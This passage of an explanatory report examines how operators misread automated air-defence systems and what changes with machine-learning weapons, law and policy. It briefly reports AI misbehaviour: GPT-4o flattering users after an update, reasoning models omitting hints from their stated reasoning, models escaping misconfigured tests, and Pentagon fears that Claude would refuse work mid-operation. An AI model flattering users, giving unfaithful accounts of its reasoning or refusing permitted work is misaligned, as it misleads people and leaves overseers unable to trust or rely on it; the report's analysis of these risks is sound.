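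An example is the order to fire a ship's air-defence missile. The losses to prevent are shooting down a friendly or civil aircraft and letting an enemy missile hit the ship. One unsafe action is ordering fire when the identification data are too old to describe the aircraft now on the screen.

| How it could happen | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|
| The IFF (identification friend or foe) receiver fails, and the screen keeps old replies or shows "no reply" | Test the receiver regularly against a known transponder, and show "IFF not working" when it fails |
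| The data link drops out, and the screen keeps the last reports | Show the age of each report, and fade the symbol as it gets older |
| The radar keeps updating an aircraft's position, so an identity assigned ten minutes ago looks current | Record the time of the identity separately from the time of the position |
| The software matches a reply to the wrong track or to none | Show unmatched replies close to the track |
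| One watch knows about a fault, but the next does not | Keep the fault on the screen until someone repairs it, and make the new watch acknowledge it |
| The data are current when the officer decides, but out of date by the time the missile leaves | Check their age again just before launch |
| The screen shows the fault, but nobody looks | Repeat the warning beside the firing key when someone reaches for it |

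Engineers then have to decide how old is too old. Suppose a friendly jet reports its position by data link and flies at 250 metres per second, and the radar shows another aircraft five kilometres from it. The software can safely match the report to the jet only while the jet must still be closer to the reported position than the other aircraft is:

Maximum age = distance between the aircraft / (2 × speed) = 5,000 / (2 × 250) = 10 seconds

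If the aircraft are one kilometre apart, the limit falls to two seconds. A single fixed limit would therefore be too strict in empty skies and too loose in crowded ones. If the software also had the jet's course, it could predict the jet's movement and accept older reports.

In wartime, a warning that the officer can override in one step is probably better than a block on the fire order whenever the data are stale. With a block, an enemy could stop the ship from firing by jamming its data link, which would lead to the second loss in the analysis. In peacetime, when a real attack is much less likely, a block might be worth the risk.

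STPA gives no probabilities, so it does not show which of these problems to fix first. The Gettysburg's experience suggests starting with the IFF faults and the handover, though the Navy has not said whether its repairs include a clear warning. Leveson has reported that an early STPA of the American missile-defence system found so many ways to launch an interceptor by accident that officials delayed the system by six months. Many of these accidental launches could happen with every part working as intended. Her report is encouraging, but she developed the method, and the result does not show how many dangers the analysts missed.

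### What can the operator know from the screen?

A more formal method compares what operators need to know with what their displays reveal. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, start from a strict definition of knowledge:

An operator knows a fact in a given situation if the fact is true in every situation that looks the same to the operator.

The simplest example is a warning light for low brake fluid. If the light is off, either there is enough fluid or the fluid is low and the light is broken, and the driver cannot tell which from the driver's seat.

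People don't work out every logical consequence of what they see, so Moses and Shamo also define a more limited kind of knowledge. It includes what the display shows, what a trained person sees in it at once and what follows from one round of applying rules learned in training. Unlike knowledge in the strict sense, it may be false. They then require two properties:

- Soundness: everything the operator concludes is true.
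- Adequacy: whenever the system is in an unacceptable state, the operator knows it.

They prove that in a sound system an operator cannot have the limited kind of knowledge without also having the strict kind. So if an acceptable state and a dangerous one look identical to the operator, no training can make the operator's knowledge both sound and adequate. The designers have to change the system, usually by showing the operator more information.

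They tested the method on the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator finished entering the treatment, then went back and edited it so quickly that the machine never registered the change.

| | Machine registers the edit | Machine misses the edit |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen shows | New values, ready to treat | New values, ready to treat |
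| What the machine delivers | Treatment with the new values | Treatment with the old values |
| What the operator concludes | Ready to treat | Ready to treat |
| Is she right? | Yes | No |

The operator's knowledge was not sound, because she could conclude that the machine was ready when it was not, or adequate, because nothing showed her when the treatment was wrong. Moses and Shamo propose that the screen show "not ready" until the machine has processed the edit. In their model, this change alone makes her knowledge sound and adequate, though the real machine had several other design flaws.

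A health indicator would show the crew when their ship's IFF was broken, but they would still need another way to tell a friendly jet from an enemy missile, such as the flight schedule or a radio call to the carrier.

The method has two limits for air defence. A target's identity is rarely certain in battle, so a crew that waited for perfect knowledge would hardly ever fire. The method also assumes that operators notice and understand what the screen shows. The Taiwanese missile console would have passed on that point because it displayed missile 3 as live, yet the petty officer missed this. Moses and Shamo do not recommend a separate indicator for every fact, because that would create a different problem.

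Physical controls might make some conditions harder to miss. Goedicke and colleagues cite the collision of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain, whose crew had to steer through touchscreen menus that hid important settings. They propose switches that move when the automation changes a setting, and buttons that become stiff or retract when pressing them would be unsafe. An operator could override some of them by pushing harder. On the Taiwanese corvette, the firing key could have stayed stiff while a live missile was connected during a test. Goedicke's team has only early prototypes and has not tried them on a weapon.

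### Tests with ordinary crews and broken equipment

Trials on a test range can make a system look safer than it is. If every target is an enemy, a crew that fires at everything gets a perfect score. To find friendly-fire problems, testers need to include many friendly aircraft, some of them off schedule or with broken transponders.

They also have to break the equipment on purpose. Suppose a crew would fire at a friendly aircraft in 30% of the trials in which the IFF had failed without warning, and that such failures happened naturally in one trial in 100. The chance of seeing at least one mistake in ten trials would be:

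- With natural failures: 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 3%
- With the IFF switched off every time: 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

The testers should mix in trials with working equipment, so that the crew do not come to expect the fault.

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Its 2013 assessment, *Patriot*, found that training had not prepared crews for complex engagements, as in the two previous tests of this kind. The Army had moved many experienced operators to other units before the test, which made the results worse. But it also moved experienced operators in normal service, so the test may have been quite realistic.

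The office said the Army had addressed 14 of 21 earlier recommendations. It still wanted tests during large exercises with many kinds of aircraft, crews with a normal range of skill and targets launched without notice. It also wanted a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target, the kind of weapon Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for ten years earlier.

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size, on the grounds that some of its work was redundant. It is unclear how this has affected trials of air-defence crews, but a smaller office can presumably watch fewer of them.

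In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. A joint task force for autonomous warfare would handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The project's leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems to expand, but did not say when operational testing would begin, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The project could put ordinary soldiers at the controls much earlier than before, which would help find confusing displays. But the task force would not be an independent judge of weapons it has to deploy quickly, and crews' mistakes in combat can kill people.

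A separate memo on anti-drone weapons bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, commanders should weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon, and delivering a system counts as a success only if operators have the training and permission to use it lawfully and safely. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon later issued a corrected version.

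The rule against repeating reviews is reasonable, because a duplicate review adds no protection, but a material change can be hard to recognise. The Patriot battery at Dhahran ran the same software that worked elsewhere, but it stayed switched on for 100 hours. Reviewers who looked only for changes to the equipment would have missed that, so they should also ask how long, where and near whom a unit will use the weapon.

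Oversight of the military's newer AI projects is also thin. GAO auditors surveyed officials from ten of them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Six had identified risks in operational use, which may be a good sign, since it means they had looked for them. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). A council meant to share lessons between departments did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 (The Vanguard USA, *GAO*).

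### The duties in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it covers Patriot and Aegis as well as newer systems. Its main requirements for operators are these:

- The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators.
- It must give them feedback on the system's status.
- It must give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
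- The armed services must test the system realistically, and train operators and commanders in what it can and cannot do.
- If the system cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended, it must stop or ask for further input.

Firlej and Taeihagh point out that most of this is control through design, which people exercise long before a battle. Only the last requirement, to stop or ask, involves direct control during an engagement.

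The requirements are sensible but hard to enforce, because the directive does not say how to measure whether an interface is understandable. A stricter version might require that at least 95% of crews notice an unannounced IFF failure before they fire. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need 59 independent trials without a miss, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. That would be expensive with real crews and aircraft, but testers could run most of the trials in simulators.

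The directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update by early September, with annual reviews to follow. No revision seems to have been published, so the 2023 requirements are probably still in force. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also make some of the testing rules law, but does not explain what human judgment would involve. Without a definition, a military service could claim to comply because an officer pressed a button.

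### Patriot practice and Aegis practice

Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. The two systems have similar automatic functions, so differences in how crews relied on them should come largely from the organisations.

The Army gave automation a larger role in Patriot than the Navy did in Aegis. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and its training relied on drills. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff "is de facto a fully automated system." In the Navy, several qualified sailors took part in identifying a track, and they could do so by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. The Navy also warned them in training manuals that equipment might fail.

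Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither the Army's approach nor the Navy's prevents every accident, and they cite the Vincennes as a case where the Navy's failed. They published their comparison in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down an American jet. Investigators later criticised its crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, a fault that Kahn and colleagues associate with the Army.

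The shootdown weakens the idea that the Navy has a lasting habit of distrusting its machines. Even the Vincennes crew were too quick to believe their IFF indicator. Such a habit depends on each crew's training and on whether anyone tells them what has stopped working. But the shootdown supports the broader conclusion that training and procedures shape how people use the same equipment, because poor group training and unreported faults were among its causes.

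The comparison between the Army and the Navy cannot show which service was safer, because it rests on a handful of accidents and the crews differed in size, in the threats they faced and in the information they had. Friendly-fire incidents were still frequent when the Army tested an Aegis-style control team for Patriot, so copying the Navy's team without its training may achieve little.

### Rules for the crew on watch

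Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for what users understand, with new qualifications after major upgrades if necessary. To meet such a standard, each member of a weapon crew should be able to complete the launch procedure and also explain what the software uses to identify an aircraft, what a missing reply means and what will happen if someone makes the launchers ready in the current mode. Experiments suggest that practice with faults helps people check a machine more carefully, though it does not prevent every error.

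Crews need a formal way to hand over known faults. Airlines label instruments that do not work, so the next crew does not have to remember a briefing. A weapon crew could do the same on the console, and the officer taking over could repeat each fault aloud. The label should tell the new watch how to use the equipment, so "no reply does not mean hostile" is better than "IFF intermittent".

Commanders should also decide who may select automatic mode, and for which directions, heights and types of target. The crew should announce every change and repeat the setting at each handover. A timer could prompt the crew every half hour to confirm that they still need automatic mode, but it should not switch the mode off by itself, because during an attack the crew might then wait for missiles that would never launch.

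Another rule could require crews to state the mode aloud before changing the launchers' status. In the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, making the launchers ready also made them fire, and this rule would have given someone a chance to notice that the batteries were in automatic mode.

People too junior to start an engagement should still have the authority to stop one. Suppose a missile takes 20 seconds to reach its target, and the crew can still destroy it in flight. If a warning passes through three people who take five seconds each, someone must notice the mistake within the first five seconds. If any sailor can call a ceasefire directly to the person at the console in five seconds, the crew has 15 seconds to notice it. Crews would need to rehearse the call, because people aboard the Gettysburg ignored calls to stop or did not hear them.

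A mistaken ceasefire could let a real missile through, but in most cases the captain could quickly reverse it, unlike a hit on a friendly aircraft.

### What the remedies cost

Extra checks take time, and the cost depends on the threat. Suppose a ship detects a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away and the crew spend ten seconds checking its identity:

| Missile's speed | Time until it hits | Share of that time used by the check |
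|---|---|---|
| 300 metres per second | 83 seconds | 12% |
| 900 metres per second | 28 seconds | 36% |

A check that operators have time to make against the slower missile might delay them fatally against the faster one. This is a good reason to do as much as possible before an attack, such as testing the IFF, learning when friendly jets will return and agreeing which mode to use, because those steps then take no time from the engagement.

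Showing the age of all the data would also fill the screen, since 60 tracks with five sources of identification each would produce 300 ages to read. The system should therefore show the age only when it exceeds a limit, and give most prominence to the track that someone is about to fire at. Too many warnings can hide the most important one. Kahn and colleagues describe how a flurry of alerts made it extremely hard for the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, to recognise that the aircraft had stalled.

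People also learn to ignore or switch off alerts. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more warnings for drivers who stopped paying attention. But drivers could ignore some of the changes, and the American road safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later. At Minab, according to CNN's sources, commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date.

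Crews will take a warning more seriously if it is rare and usually right, and if it tells them what to do next. Recording who overrode a warning, and why, would also help, at least for planned strikes. The Pentagon's counter-drone memo already requires a signed explanation from anyone who rejects a request to use a system. Commanders could require the same from anyone who approves a strike on a target whose data the system has marked as out of date.

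## Do the lessons hold for weapons that use machine learning?

Most of the lessons hold for weapons that use machine learning, because operators can still mistake which mode the weapon is in, rely on old data or get more false alarms than real ones. But some methods that investigators used to find earlier faults no longer work well. Nobody writes the rules such a weapon uses to recognise a target, and retraining it can change its behaviour in ways its makers did not intend.

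In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples, such as labelled pictures of tanks and lorries, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. It may have millions or billions of these numbers.

### What stays the same

Like Patriot's software, a learned classifier can be very accurate and still raise mostly false alarms if real targets are rare. Old data also cause errors in learned software, and a language model's fluent summary of an old file may make the file's mistakes harder to notice.

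Modes also remain a source of confusion for operators. Some drones let a pilot choose a target and then fly the last stretch on their own, so jamming the radio link cannot stop them. The pilot needs to know whether the drone will abort the attack or look for a similar target if it loses the first one.

Operators can also be wrong about a system's surroundings. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had let its models reach real organisations. The people running the tests evidently thought the models were confined to a simulation.

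### What machine learning changes

Aegis and Patriot classify by rules that people wrote. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes such programs as often reliable in predictable settings and poor in novel ones. When one fails, investigators can read the rules. RAF investigators found that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and GAO's auditors found the faulty clock calculation behind the Dhahran failure. Investigators could not read a trained network's criteria for a missile in this way, because no line of its code defines one.

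Researchers can trace part of what happens inside a neural network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic followed how a version of Claude added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer, another computed its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. But the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. After an accident with a weapon that uses machine learning, investigators might know what the sensor recorded and what the software's output was, but not why the software produced that output.

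Learned software also makes more errors on inputs unlike its training data. *WILDS*, published in 2021 by Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, is a set of tests for this problem. In one test, a program learned to recognise the use of buildings and land in satellite images, with categories that included schools and military facilities. It trained on images from before 2013. On images from 2016 onwards, it was right about 53% of the time overall but only 32% of the time in Africa. Similarly, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the military program Maven recognised tanks in images about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers, and that Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow.

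Written rules also fail in unfamiliar conditions, as they did in the Tornado case, but engineers can read the rules and work out some of the cases where they will fail. With a learned program, engineers mostly have to find these cases by testing. Horowitz and colleagues add that an enemy can craft inputs that make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence.

An update can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI's tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. Updates to ordinary software cause faults too, but engineers can compare the old code with the new. Retraining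 can alter almost every number in a network at once, so a weapon retrained to recognise a new drone might become worse at recognising a friendly helicopter.

Some learned systems can also explain their answers, but the explanations may be wrong. When Lindsey's team asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested this more systematically in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

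An officer who asks a targeting program why it classified a building as a depot might therefore get a plausible reason that played no part in the classification. Experiments suggest that such explanations can make people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. The danger is greater with language models than with a drone's image classifier, which usually gives only a label and a score.

### Scharre's argument about repeated errors

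Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, set out the best-known argument about their accidents in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He starts from the view that no amount of testing removes every fault from a complex system. When a person makes a mistake, it is usually a single mistake, and someone else in the same position might act differently. Copies of one program in the same conditions will all make the same mistake, and will go on making it until somebody stops them or they run out of ammunition. The damage therefore depends on how quickly people can intervene:

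Mistaken attacks = weapons affected × attacks per weapon per minute × minutes until someone stops them

If 20 weapons each make one mistaken attack every two minutes and their commanders take six minutes to stop them, the weapons will make 60 mistaken attacks. If a person has to approve each attack, that person may notice the problem after the first one.

This argument holds even if the software makes fewer mistakes than people on average. Suppose 100 missile batteries each meet one friendly aircraft in unusual conditions:

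| | 100 human crews | 100 copies of one program |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake | 2% for each crew, independently | 1% that every copy makes it |
| Average number of mistakes | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of ten or more mistakes | Less than 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

The program makes half as many mistakes on average, but it is far more likely to cause a disaster.

Patriot's record in 2003 fits the argument fairly well. The same software misclassified the Tornado and, ten days later, the F/A-18. When it misclassified the F/A-18, a crew further south apparently saw a similar false missile track and avoided a second shootdown by waiting to check it.

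Driverless taxis provide a more recent example. By early December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded about 20 cases in which Waymo's taxis illegally passed stopped school buses, including some after the company had updated its software to prevent this. A district official said that about 98% of human drivers who got one ticket for passing a stopped school bus never got another.

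Scharre's contrast between people and machines is a matter of degree, because people with the same training and the same display also make the same mistakes. The Army had taught all its Patriot crews to trust the system, and several reviewers accepted the same wrong record at Minab. One advantage of a fault shared by machines is that engineers who find and fix it can correct every copy within days, much faster than the Army could retrain its Patriot crews. But the first correction may not work, as the Waymo case shows.

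### Human opacity, mass testing and automatic checks

Some people reply that human judgement is opaque too. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the one they found more attractive. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs, and many participants explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Nobody has fully explained why the Vincennes crew reported a descent.

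This is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete explanation of every machine decision, but a weaker one to Scharre. Commanders have long experience of how tired or frightened people make mistakes, whereas learned software can fail on an image that any person would find easy. A fault in a program that runs on a thousand weapons also affects more decisions than one officer's odd reasoning.

A better reply is that engineers can test machines far more than people. A simulator can put a classifier through a million encounters overnight, including cases too dangerous to stage with real aircraft, and no crew could do the same. However, the result applies only to conditions like those in the test:

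Real error rate = (1 − u) × a + u × b

Here u is the share of real encounters unlike anything in the test, a is the error rate in familiar conditions and b is the rate in unfamiliar ones. Suppose the software makes one error in 100,000 familiar encounters but is wrong in 10% of unfamiliar ones. If only 1% of real encounters are unfamiliar, the overall error rate will be about one in 1,000, or 100 times the rate in the test. More tests in familiar conditions would not reveal this. Testers would do better to look for unfamiliar conditions and to repeat the important tests after each update.

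The case for automation is strongest where software checks a target that people have already chosen. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Its crew meant to hit another building a few hundred metres away. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without a copy. About a minute before firing, they sent the target's coordinates to a headquarters that had the list, and nobody there noticed the match. A program could have compared the coordinates with the list in less than a second.

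Public maps could extend such checks to places missing from military lists. The Minab school was easy to find online, so an automatic search might well have flagged it. Reviewing the flagged targets would be manageable. If a program flagged 50 out of 1,000 targets and each took an analyst 20 minutes to examine, the review would take about 17 hours of work, or less than two hours for a team of ten.

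Maps have gaps, though, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school, so a flag should send the target back to a person rather than cancel the strike automatically. Staff would also have to remember that a missing flag does not prove a target is military. Scharre's argument applies less to checks of this kind, because software that can only pause a strike cannot start a series of wrong ones, although it could still miss every school in a badly mapped region.

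### What the law requires people to understand

The laws of war require governments and commanders to know enough about a weapon's effects, but they do not require an operator to know how it works inside. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined that treaty but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A review of machine-learning software covers only the version examined, so a retrained version arguably needs a new review. States have not agreed on how large a change should require one.

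Commanders must also take precautions in each attack, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military. This is harder with an autonomous weapon because the commander does not know exactly what it will hit, or when. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that commanders must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. That may be possible for a ship's gun that fires at missiles over empty sea for ten minutes, but it is hardly possible for a drone that searches a town for ten hours.

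The type of target matters too, because a warship is always a military target, but an ordinary bus is one only while it carries troops. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC points out that such a bus may have gone back to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons "whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained", and those that target people directly. It would allow others but limit their targets, area, duration and scale of use. It argues that existing law may already forbid some opaque weapons, such as those that keep learning after activation, because nobody can reliably direct them at military targets. This argument applies less clearly to most trained networks, which stay fixed between updates.

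The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) raises particular concern about "non-deterministic" AI, which can give different answers to the same input. This variation makes testing harder, but a program that always gives the same answer to the same input can still surprise its operators when the input is new.

The word "sufficiently" is open to interpretation. Testers might be able to predict a weapon's effects without understanding how it works. For example, they might establish that it misidentifies one target in 10,000 over open sea but be unable to explain any single error. The prediction matters more to civilians nearby, but investigators need the explanation to prevent the next accident. A treaty that required a full explanation of every output might rule out almost any weapon with a large neural network, while one that required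 only predictable effects would allow some of these weapons in narrow conditions.

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon includes mines and automatic ship guns but excludes decision-support software. A treaty that used this definition would not cover a system like Maven, even if officers approved its recommendations without checking them.

Opponents of a binding treaty argue that existing law is enough. The United States also denies that automation necessarily removes human judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh quote its delegation as saying "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation." For example, people could decide beforehand that a weapon may attack only radars of a certain type within a certain area. Horowitz and colleagues, writing about nuclear forces, say that well-used automation can reduce accidents and give leaders more time to decide, but they warn that countries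 which fear losing their ability to retaliate may accept riskier automation.

This is a fair objection to a total ban, but the ICRC is not asking for one. The disagreement is over whether states need specific, binding limits or can apply the general rules themselves. Under general rules, each government judges whether it understands its own weapon well enough, and the accidents suggest that armed forces have often been overconfident about that.

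### The November 2026 conference

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. All 128 member states must agree to any decision. In September 2026 a group of government experts reached consensus on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

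A July draft of that text would have prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and to be tested in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to restore a rule from an earlier version that limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

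The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November without starting treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the experts have two years to do this and to recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

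About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, adds Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey to the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also says that European and NATO countries, China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one. These two statements seem to conflict for Britain, France and Germany, unless they would accept a protocol later but not commit to one now. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates had looked for a compromise.

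The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Both descriptions are reasonable, because states had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons, but any one state can still block it. Existing law applies in the meantime (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

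### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon have fought over who decides whether a machine-learning system is reliable enough for a weapon. Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using the AI model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and later gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

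Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make its systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

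The Pentagon holds that private companies should not constrain military action. In March Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed from its systems within 180 days. Officials feared that Claude might refuse to work during an operation and that people might die as a result, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). They cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. They also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to particular operations.

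The Pentagon has twice designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, under different laws, and two courts have ruled differently on the designations. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that on 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called the first "illegal and baseless". Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The dissenting judge thought that the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

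Updates to Claude were central to the appeals court's reasoning. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. But the court said that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not use AI that stayed "trapped in amber", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

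Anthropic and the Pentagon are therefore both worried about behaviour they cannot fully predict. Anthropic fears that Claude would attack the wrong target, and the Pentagon fears that it would refuse to help attack the right one. Changing supplier would not remove either danger, because another company would also train and update its model.

Anthropic knows its model better than the Pentagon does, but Amodei's statement includes no test results that outsiders could check. The Pentagon can reasonably argue that weapons policy is the government's to set, and its Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing. But a contract that allows any lawful use does not make an unreliable weapon safe. The court rulings were about procurement law and free speech, so they did not settle whether Claude could safely control a weapon.

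On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).
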